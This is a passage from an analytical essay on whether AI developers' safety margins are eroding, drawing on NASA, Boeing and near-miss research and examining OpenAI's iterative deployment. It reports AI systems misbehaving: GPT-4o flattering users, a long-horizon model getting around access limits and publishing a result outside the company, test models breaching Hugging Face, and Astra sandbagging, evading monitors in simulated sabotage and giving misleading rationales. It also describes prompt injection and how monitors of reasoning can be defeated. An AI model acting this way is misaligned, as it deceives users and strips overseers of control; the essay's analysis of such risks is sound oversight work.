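Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle. In AI, the paper attributes this pressure to competition between a few companies and to rivalry between the United States and China. It says the burden of proof has shifted, as it did at NASA, so that staff must prove danger to win a delay. The competition is evident, but the shift is an inference. The paper supports it with four works about AI races and cooperation between companies, three of which date from 2014 to 2018, before the current competition began. Measuring the shift would require examining actual release decisions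 and counting how often staff had to meet that burden.

Past success had created false assurance in spaceflight before the shuttle. According to the space historian Andrew Chaikin, many people did not expect a fire in the Apollo spacecraft because the earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had used pure oxygen without one. In 1967, a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground. Barkett and colleagues find the same reasoning in AI when a developer takes good benchmark scores and a release without incident as proof that the model and its tests are sound.

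Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, makes a similar charge about software that lets AI models act on text from untrusted sources, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Willison (2025) quotes him in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* as writing that companies skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Researchers have documented that benchmarks have weaknesses and models are unreliable, but it is still a matter of argument how far a run of releases without incident changes the minds of the people who approve the next one.

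The paper illustrates structural secrecy with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them, because they could not treat every anomaly as a crisis. When a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor. The relevant information existed within the plant but had not reached the people who needed it. The paper suggests that safety researchers, product teams and executives in AI companies can be separated in a similar way, and that a team that finds a flaw may have no power to change the release. The evidence for this is still mostly the resignations of safety researchers, which are ambiguous.

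The Boeing 737 MAX shows how oversight can erode. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines from paying for simulator training. The larger new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing increased how far it could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

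The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, was supposed to check the design, but Boeing employees acting as its authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had made this seem reasonable, and trust gradually replaced independent checking. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

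The case does not fit the drift view perfectly, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them. The same project can evidently involve both sincere drift in the design and deliberate concealment from the regulator.

Barkett and colleagues compare Boeing's self-certification to the way AI developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. This is their best-supported comparison, because anyone can read the frameworks. But the word "erosion" fits poorly, because the FAA had strong legal powers and handed much of the work back to the manufacturer, while AI developers never faced a regulator of that kind. SB 53 and the European Code have increased outside oversight from very little. Barkett and colleagues also say that outsiders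 fall further behind the developers' expertise every year, which is plausible, but they offer no measurement of the gap.

### Testing false assurance

Case histories cannot easily show that good luck makes people take more risk, because decisions differ in so many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can keep the danger the same and change only the luck. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) report several such experiments with students and with NASA employees and contractors. They studied near misses, which are events in which chance helped to prevent a failure.

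In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings to the manager who had succeeded and the one who had been lucky, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who had failed. In the second set of studies, people chose between a safer and a riskier course, and those who knew about near misses chose the riskier one more often. According to the paper's supplement, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants in one of these experiments the same failure data, but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. In another task, students made daily operating decisions for payoffs, guided by estimates of wheel damage.

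Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the calculated probability of failure from how dangerous a situation feels. They found that people's sense of danger had fallen even where their estimate of the probability might not have. If that is right, a company's documented risk estimate can stay the same while the people who read it grow more relaxed.

A success can be a reason to feel safer, but usually only slightly. Suppose an engineer thinks a design is equally likely to be good, failing 1% of the time, or bad, failing 10% of the time. Her average estimate of the risk is 5.5%, and one success should lower it to about 5.3%. Suppose instead that the part works but comes back damaged, and that this kind of near miss happens on 5% of uses if the design is good and 30% if it is bad. The probability that the design is bad then rises to 86%, and her estimate of the risk should rise to 8.7%, even though nothing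 failed.

Other researchers have found the underlying habits too. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a 1988 experiment in which people judged medical decisions, this time with 692 participants instead of 20. People again rated a decision more highly when it happened to turn out well.

The 2025 experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* used coin tosses, where skill is impossible. After an initial set of predictions, participants bet on how many of the next five tosses they would call correctly. They could take a certain 25 cents or choose a riskier bet, up to $8 for getting all five right. The $8 bet pays once in 32 attempts on average, so it is also worth 25 cents. The best choice, $2 for at least three correct, is worth a dollar on average. In three experiments, people who had been luckier at first placed riskier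 bets, with regression coefficients between 0.10 and 0.17. A fourth found a similar pattern in what people said they would be willing to bet. Another, which measured risk-taking only as yes or no, found no effect.

Expertise does not seem to be reliable protection. A Newswise release describes later studies by Dillon, Tinsley and others in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods or hurricanes after a near miss. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) links such choices to giving too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often failure generally happens.

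But near misses do not always have this effect. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes research on Hurricane Bertha, which threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina. The researchers checked whether residents then ignored warnings about Hurricane Fran, and did not find a "cry wolf" effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) attributes part of the variation to how people interpret the event. People relax if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but take more care if they see it as one that nearly did.

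Leaders can influence which of these readings prevails. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports a study by Dillon, Peter Madsen and others of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near misses as such when its leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of other goals. Few people reported near misses during the period when the shuttle Columbia flew. Foam debris had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster, and in 2003 another strike led to the loss of Columbia and its crew. Other changes at NASA may explain part of the pattern, but the study counts against any claim that drift is inevitable.

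### Safety debt

Normalisation of deviance requires a norm to deviate from. NASA had one, because its O-rings were not supposed to erode. AI developers are still writing many of their norms, and an industry without mature standards can come to treat common practice as the standard, so a company could drift a long way without breaking any rule.

Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, define safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps that have built up between an AI system's actual safety approach and the approach it needs. The developer's own safety claims are a practical starting point for working out what the system needs. For example, a company may claim that it would notice a model misusing its access, and rely on a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. If newer models' reasoning is harder to read, the company needs a better monitor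 to support its claim.

The principal of this debt is what it would cost to close the gap now. The interest is the extra cost that builds up while the company waits. Exposure is the harm that the gap could allow in the meantime. Suppose a suitable monitor would cost $2 million today, and each product the company builds around the old monitor adds $1 million to that cost. After five products the cost is $7 million, of which $5 million is interest. If the gap also carries a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, the exposure averages $5 million a year. The company will see the engineering bill when it does the work, but it may never see the exposure, and most of that may fall on other people.

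The idea of safety debt comes from technical debt, software engineers' name for the future work they create by choosing a quick solution. Wallich and Douglas give four reasons safety debt is harder to manage.

- Capabilities and uses change unpredictably, so a safeguard that was adequate for a chatbot may be inadequate when the same model can run software, even though nobody has touched the safeguard.
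- Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. A programmer usually knows roughly how to tidy up bad code, but no budget guarantees a reliable way to detect a model that behaves well only during tests.
- The harm falls largely on third parties, whereas much of the cost of messy code falls on the company that wrote it.
- Attackers, and possibly AI systems themselves, may actively exploit a gap. A weakness that would rarely cause trouble by accident can become dangerous once someone looks for it.

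The second of these fits the metaphor less well, because a borrower normally knows how to repay. When no solution exists yet, a developer can limit its exposure only by restricting what the system does or by not releasing it. Wallich and Douglas say the debt is growing rapidly at the frontier, but this is a judgement about the field made in a position paper, and nobody has measured the total. They propose that developers keep a register of known gaps, which would provide a starting point for measuring it.

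Safety debt can also begin with a deliberate choice. A manager may postpone a safeguard to meet a deadline, intending to build it later. Then the manager changes jobs, the release goes well, and the next team treats the temporary arrangement as normal, perhaps without knowing that a safeguard was postponed.

### Sincere belief or calculation

Vaughan contrasted her account with one based on the "amoral calculator", an executive who breaks a safety rule after deciding that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The incentive view does not assume that anyone is quite so cynical, but its remedies mostly work by changing such a calculation. They do much less for people who have sincerely misjudged the danger.

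In the earlier example, a release has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a month of testing would remove that risk at a cost of $5 million. If the law made the company pay for all of the damage, a manager who knew the true risk would count an expected loss of $20 million and order the test. A manager who believed the risk was 0.1% would count only $1 million and skip it. Full liability would fail in the second case because the manager did not know the true risk. Better information would fix that, but it would not change the decision of a manager who already knew the risk was 2% and whose company would bear only a tenth of the loss.

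Barkett and colleagues therefore doubt that more rules and accountability will be enough, since drift can continue while everyone complies. They favour safety staff who report outside the chain of command that wants to ship. NASA's *The next space flight accident* (2024) also suggests that its engineers repeatedly ask themselves whether cost, schedule or political pressure is distorting their judgement of risk. Such questions can help sincere people but do little to stop someone who has already decided to take the gamble.

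Most real cases probably involve both. Tinsley writes that organisations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of dysfunctional leadership, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute. Incentives can shape beliefs too. If companies judge lucky managers as highly as good ones, as participants did in the first near-miss study, they will promote some people whose risks have mostly turned out well. Those people may then take more risks because they sincerely expect them to work.

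### How much the accidents can prove

The best-known histories of drift all end in disaster, which seriously limits them as evidence. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article in Harvard Business Review, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. This finding does not show how many organisations had similar near misses but no disaster.

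Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 organisations drift, and that ten of the 1,000 suffer a disaster, nine of them among the drifters. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find drift in nine cases out of ten. But about 99% of the drifting organisations would have avoided disaster, and drift would have raised the chance of one from 0.5% to 1.1%. That drift makes disaster more likely is a much weaker claim than that it leads to disaster, though doubling the risk could still be intolerable where the possible loss is enormous.

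Barkett and colleagues accept this. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and say that the cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests the process is common, but the more common it is, the less its presence alone helps to predict which organisations are heading for disaster.

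Hindsight is also a problem, because relaxing a precaution is sometimes the right decision. NASA quarantined the crews of its first Moon landings in case they brought back dangerous microbes. It dropped the practice after Apollo 14, once scientists had examined the astronauts and lunar samples and found no sign of life. That decision rested on evidence about the danger itself. With the O-rings, officials relied heavily on the fact that the shuttle had come back, even though engineers had evidence that the joint was not working as designed.

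Drift is in some ways harder to detect in AI than in the historical cases, and in other ways easier. An inspector can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but may be unable to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or an ordinary error. However, AI companies employ large safety teams and publicly discuss the dangers of their own products. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the field is much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation doesn't change, but admit that this is hard to verify.

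Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. If developers are learning, changes to their safety frameworks should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, and the rules should become more permissive over time. The test could distinguish healthy revision from erosion, but it would be less useful for distinguishing drift from calculation. For example, OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival's release fits the test's pattern for normalisation. Yet OpenAI wrote the clause in advance, attached conditions and published it, which looks much more like a deliberate choice than unnoticed drift.

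## The case that releasing and repairing uncovers risk

OpenAI deliberately releases systems before it has found every problem with them. Its method, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release systems in steps and strengthen safeguards as problems appear. On the incentive and drift views, an early release is a loss of safety margin, but on the repair view it can also expose risks nobody knew about, while they are still small enough to fix.

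### What a laboratory can miss

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release. But it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore released new systems to a gradually widening group and offered its most capable models through its own services, where it could watch for misuse and act on it.

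Releasing a model can reveal rare faults that testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including an example. A million real conversations should include about 100, and some of those may hurt people. But if the developer recognises the fault and fixes it before the next 100 million conversations, it prevents about 10,000 more cases of dangerous advice.

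Releasing and repairing only works if today's system resembles tomorrow's. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. Developers would then learn little from weaker systems, so they would have to practise by treating those systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and expects to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. In such a world, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

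Gradual release also gives everyone else time to prepare. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI pointed out that people made the internet safe enough to use by building a whole field of cybersecurity, with encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency teams, rather than through any single policy or company. OpenAI wants something similar for AI, and people can build such defences more easily if they have seen the systems they are preparing for.

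A developer that closed every gap before release might never release anything. Wallich and Douglas warn about safety debt in *Position*, but they ask developers to track it, manage it and stop continually deferring it, not to eliminate it. That amounts to conceding that some safety debt is rational. For example, a known gap in a system that only 50 employees can use may do little harm while the company learns how to close it.

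OpenAI also sets limits on the argument. If a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, the company might test it only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had built instead of the model itself. It has written that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

How cautious this method is depends on whether the company must show that each step is safe or others must show that it is dangerous. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released it in stages over the following months. The 2025 post presents this as caution suited to a world of sudden jumps. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head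 of policy research, objected that the GPT-2 release had itself been iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He worried that OpenAI was now setting a burden of proof that would let it keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That would be the same reversal that Barkett and colleagues describe at NASA. But a company can release in steps and still require evidence of safety before each one.

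Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be that similar from one release to the next. The same doubt weakens the comparison with aircraft service records.

### More capable models as a defence

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the strongest argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI (Pachocki, 2026). Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he believes there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models. He expects people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

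He also argues that safety and capability have generally advanced together. For example, developers could monitor a model's chain of thought only once models reasoned in writing.

Pachocki writes that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that confidence in safety has to constrain how far developers scale up their systems. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

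Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called the defence argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is not quite circular, since defenders gain something by having a capability before attackers do. But that is a reason to give defenders a head start, which a developer can often do without moving as fast as possible. Suppose attackers will obtain a comparable model six months after a developer finishes its own, and defenders need four months with the model to secure the most important systems. The developer could spend the first two months on extra testing and still leave defenders enough time. Training faster would help defenders only if it widened the six-month gap, and it might not if rivals sped up too.

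### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example of release and repair is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

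The update combined several changes, including better use of memory from past conversations, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

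OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each new model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and released the update.

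The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

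OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to change how it approved updates. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy and give its expert testers' impressions more weight. It would also release some updates first to volunteers for direct feedback, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

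Supporters of iterative deployment can see this as an example of the method working. The fault was live for about five days, and the company responded by adding specific new checks. It also learned how many people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of even a year earlier. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", was delighted with the longer one and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

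Critics say OpenAI overruled a warning because of a metric. The metric was also poorly suited to detecting this fault, because flattery can raise approval, so the small user trial that was supposed to catch problems before a full release counted in the update's favour. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, OpenAI could measure whether people liked an answer much more easily than whether it was good for them.

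It is also unclear how much harm the episode did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critic's account, pointed to reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The critic thought the update had made an existing problem much worse, but did not know how often it happened. If the problem predated the update, restoring the previous version would not have fixed it. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to identify the resulting harms, prompted by Kashmir Hill's article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers.

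The episode is good evidence that OpenAI could reverse a release quickly. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed the release to find the fault, since testers had noticed something wrong beforehand and a test for sycophancy might have identified it.

### Whether repair can outrun the harm

Iterative deployment depends on harm unfolding more slowly than the developer can detect and respond to it. If a fault takes two days to notice and one day to fix, the developer can prevent only the harm that would have happened after the third day.

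A chatbot that gives bad advice often meets this condition, at least for society as a whole. Suppose a faulty update seriously harms one in a million users each week. With 500 million weekly users, that is 500 people a week. If the developer restores the old version after five days, the update harms about 360 people, and if it takes four weeks, 2,000. Neither figure is acceptable, but the total grows steadily and only until the old version is back. This is less reassuring when nobody notices the fault. A person who makes a disastrous decision on a chatbot's advice may never report it, and may even have given the answer a thumbs-up.

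An agent, an AI system that can act through software, may do its damage much faster. Suppose an agent with access to outside computer systems could cause irreversible damage within two hours of going wrong. If staff review its work once a day, the chance that a review falls within those two hours is only about 8%, and staff would still need time to intervene. If they review it hourly, at least one review will fall within the two hours, but it will help only if the reviewer recognises the problem and can stop the agent in the time left.

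*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI's most recent defence of iterative deployment, describes the company's limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured, including getting around limits on its access. OpenAI suspended its use, built new tests from the failures, improved its training, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

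This case supports the method better than GPT-4o does, because OpenAI found the problems while access was still limited. Several weeks without a serious failure is a short record, though, and one of the incidents shows how the containment condition can fail. The model's instructions allowed it to share a result only inside the company, but after about an hour it found a way to publish it outside. OpenAI quickly withdrew the publication, but other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work. No great harm followed, because the result was a better way to train a small language model, but withdrawing it would have been too late if the information had been dangerous.

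Delaying a public release may not be enough to contain an agent. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) drew this lesson from an incident that month in which OpenAI models undergoing safety tests breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Detection may also become harder as models improve. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming progressively less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing it down.

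A developer can still meet the condition by giving an agent less access, making it wait for approval before irreversible actions, or using a monitor that stops it automatically. These are all safety margins. Iterative deployment cannot replace safety margins, because the developer needs them to survive the failures it hopes to learn from.

### Robinson's objection and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026, after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express reported his conclusion that "the time for trial and error is over". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that iterative deployment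 by its nature "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable.

A supporter of releasing and repairing could accept that it produces failures, since developers learn from them, but it is harder to accept that the failures keep getting larger. Suppose the typical failure costs $1 million in the first generation of models, and ten times as much in each generation as in the one before. A single failure in the fifth generation would cost $10 billion, which could easily be more than all the earlier lessons had saved.

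Robinson wants frontier companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his call for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that ordinary human error does not lead to disaster. Aviation also learns from experience in service, so the comparison does not rule out iterative deployment. But following it would require more evidence before release than AI developers may yet be able to produce. Robinson seems to recognise this, because he also calls for "new science" to keep powerful systems under control when they operate autonomously.

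An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Kahn reports events that partly support each side. OpenAI paused some training after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which fits Robinson's complaint that the company waits for failures. But it also tightened internal security after seeing preliminary evidence of what its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could do in cyberattacks, so it does not always wait for harm. Robinson's experience of 12 launches gives his judgement weight, but his is still one insider's view of how much care is enough.

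Three questions about the record of AI developers would help decide between the incentive, drift and repair views. The first is whether safety margins have shrunk as models have improved, as the incentive and drift views predict, or have grown with the possible harm, as successful repair requires. The second is whether incidents lead to lasting correction or companies come to tolerate them. The third is whether controls inside and outside a company hold when they become costly, for example when a safety team wants to delay a valuable product. The incentive view predicts they will give way unless ignoring them costs the company more than obeying them, and the drift view predicts they will weaken through a series of reasonable-looking exceptions. The repair view depends on the controls holding, because a developer can learn safely from failures only if it is willing to stop when it finds one.

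## Whether safety margins have shrunk as models improved

If incentives drive the process, safety margins should shrink most where outsiders cannot see them and remain where a failure would quickly embarrass the company. Drift would appear as a series of small reductions, each with a reasonable explanation. If releasing models and fixing problems afterward works, safeguards should grow at least as fast as the harm a model could do.

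A developer's safety margin can shrink even if it spends more on safety every year. If engineers make a bridge 50% stronger while the lorries crossing it become twice as heavy, the bridge is closer to collapse. A fair measure of the margin compares safety measures with the model's capability, and a safety budget or headcount leaves out capability.

Model capabilities have been improving faster than before. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If safety work had only just kept up with the old pace, it would now be falling behind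 unless it had also sped up.

Nobody has a unit for dividing safety by capability, so the evidence has to come one margin at a time.

### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says GPT-4 had six months of testing, while the newer o3 had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

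The comparison probably exaggerates the cut. In 2023, OpenAI described the six months as time spent making GPT-4 safer, which includes fixing problems as well as testing for them. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said automated testing had made the work more efficient and the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can run tests in an hour that once took a team weeks.

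This is a weaker answer to two other complaints in the report. Testers sometimes give a model extra training on specialised data, such as biology, to find out what a determined user could get from it. The Financial Times said OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on an unfinished version of a model, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that those versions were almost identical to the ones it released.

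There do not seem to be comparable public figures for models released in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe a stricter sequence of steps for that model. Before staff could use Astra-based models, the models had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its instructions and limits. Their use was then restricted for a period before they became more widely available inside the company. This order is an improvement, but comparing it with 2023 or 2025 would require knowing how long each step took.

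The number of days a safety test lasts may matter more than it used to. If a model can work alone for a week, testers cannot observe a complete week-long run in five days, however many copies they run at once. Partly for this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of ten days' testing before a developer uses a new model internally, possibly rising to 90.

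The proposal covers internal use because companies use new models internally first. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that leading models spend months inside a company before release. Staff therefore have more time for testing than the final few days suggest, but the model can also do harm during those months. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not deployed internal safeguards.

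### System cards

In the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, weeks before publishing a technical report on it. It labelled the first public version "experimental". Critics said the report lacked detail.

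Both explanations could be reasonable. A minor model that adds no dangerous capability may not need a long new document, and a company may still be testing an experimental one. But the developer decides which models are minor or experimental, and users face the same risks whatever the label. Exemptions like these could also gradually weaken a norm without anyone deciding to abandon it.

OpenAI's practice with its 2026 flagship was much better. The Astra card is dated the day of the release and includes outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. A public log records later changes. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere. Later in September, it corrected some health scores because it had set up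 the test wrongly.

Those corrections show that the launch-day card was less accurate, though readers can at least find out what changed. The improvement is evidence against a steady decline, but it comes from one company's most prominent product. A good system card also does not itself make a model safer, and the Astra card is valuable largely because it reports that an important margin had shrunk.

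### Safety staff

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked staff to cut back on "side quests".

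"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

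Both accounts describe specialists dividing the work by subject, and they differ mainly on whether those specialists still form a team. The safety margin depends on whether somebody sees how the risks combine, since a model that is good at hacking may also be better at defeating the monitoring that other safety plans rely on. Jain could be that person if the findings reach her and she can delay a release, but an organisation chart can't show whether either condition holds.

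Engadget also reported that Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, the company's ethics lead, had left. Like earlier resignations, these departures are hard to interpret without knowing the reasons.

The best evidence that safety margins have not shrunk comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that the working weeks researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as OpenAI hired more people and existing staff changed their focus. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and growth sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

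That is a substantial rise, if the company's records are right. It may not mean that safety took a larger share of the research, because smaller areas may have grown faster in percentage terms. Capability was also rising quickly. In the same update, OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The two increases measure different things, and some of the better agents presumably helped with safety research. But they show how a company's safety margin can shrink even as it adds safety staff.

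### Reasoning that people can read

A readable chain of thought can help staff investigate incidents as well as prevent them. According to Peter Wildeford, a policy director at a Washington think tank, reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

Training for performance can reduce this safety margin. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can often achieve them without writing down every step. Writing also takes computing time, which gives developers a commercial reason to prefer models that write less. The effect can be worse if an automated grader penalises suspicious reasoning, because the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and continue the behaviour. OpenAI researchers demonstrated this in a 2025 experiment, and the company's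 practice is to keep written reasoning out of automated grading. This removes the most direct pressure on the model to disguise its thinking, but the pressure to write less remains.

In mid-2025, Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recounts. About a year later, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol.

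OpenAI had tested this by giving Astra a task and having a second model try to infer something about how Astra did it, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. When the second model saw only the written reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length, but in a few tests Astra still gave a plausible reason, unrelated to the hint, for an answer that the hint had affected.

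OpenAI also measured how well each model could control its reasoning on request, for example by writing it only in lower-case letters. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning will probably struggle to disguise it. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

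With Astra, the safety margin shrank but did not disappear. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could do badly on a test on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in simulated sabotage. But a highly sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught almost all the sabotage in one set of tests. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

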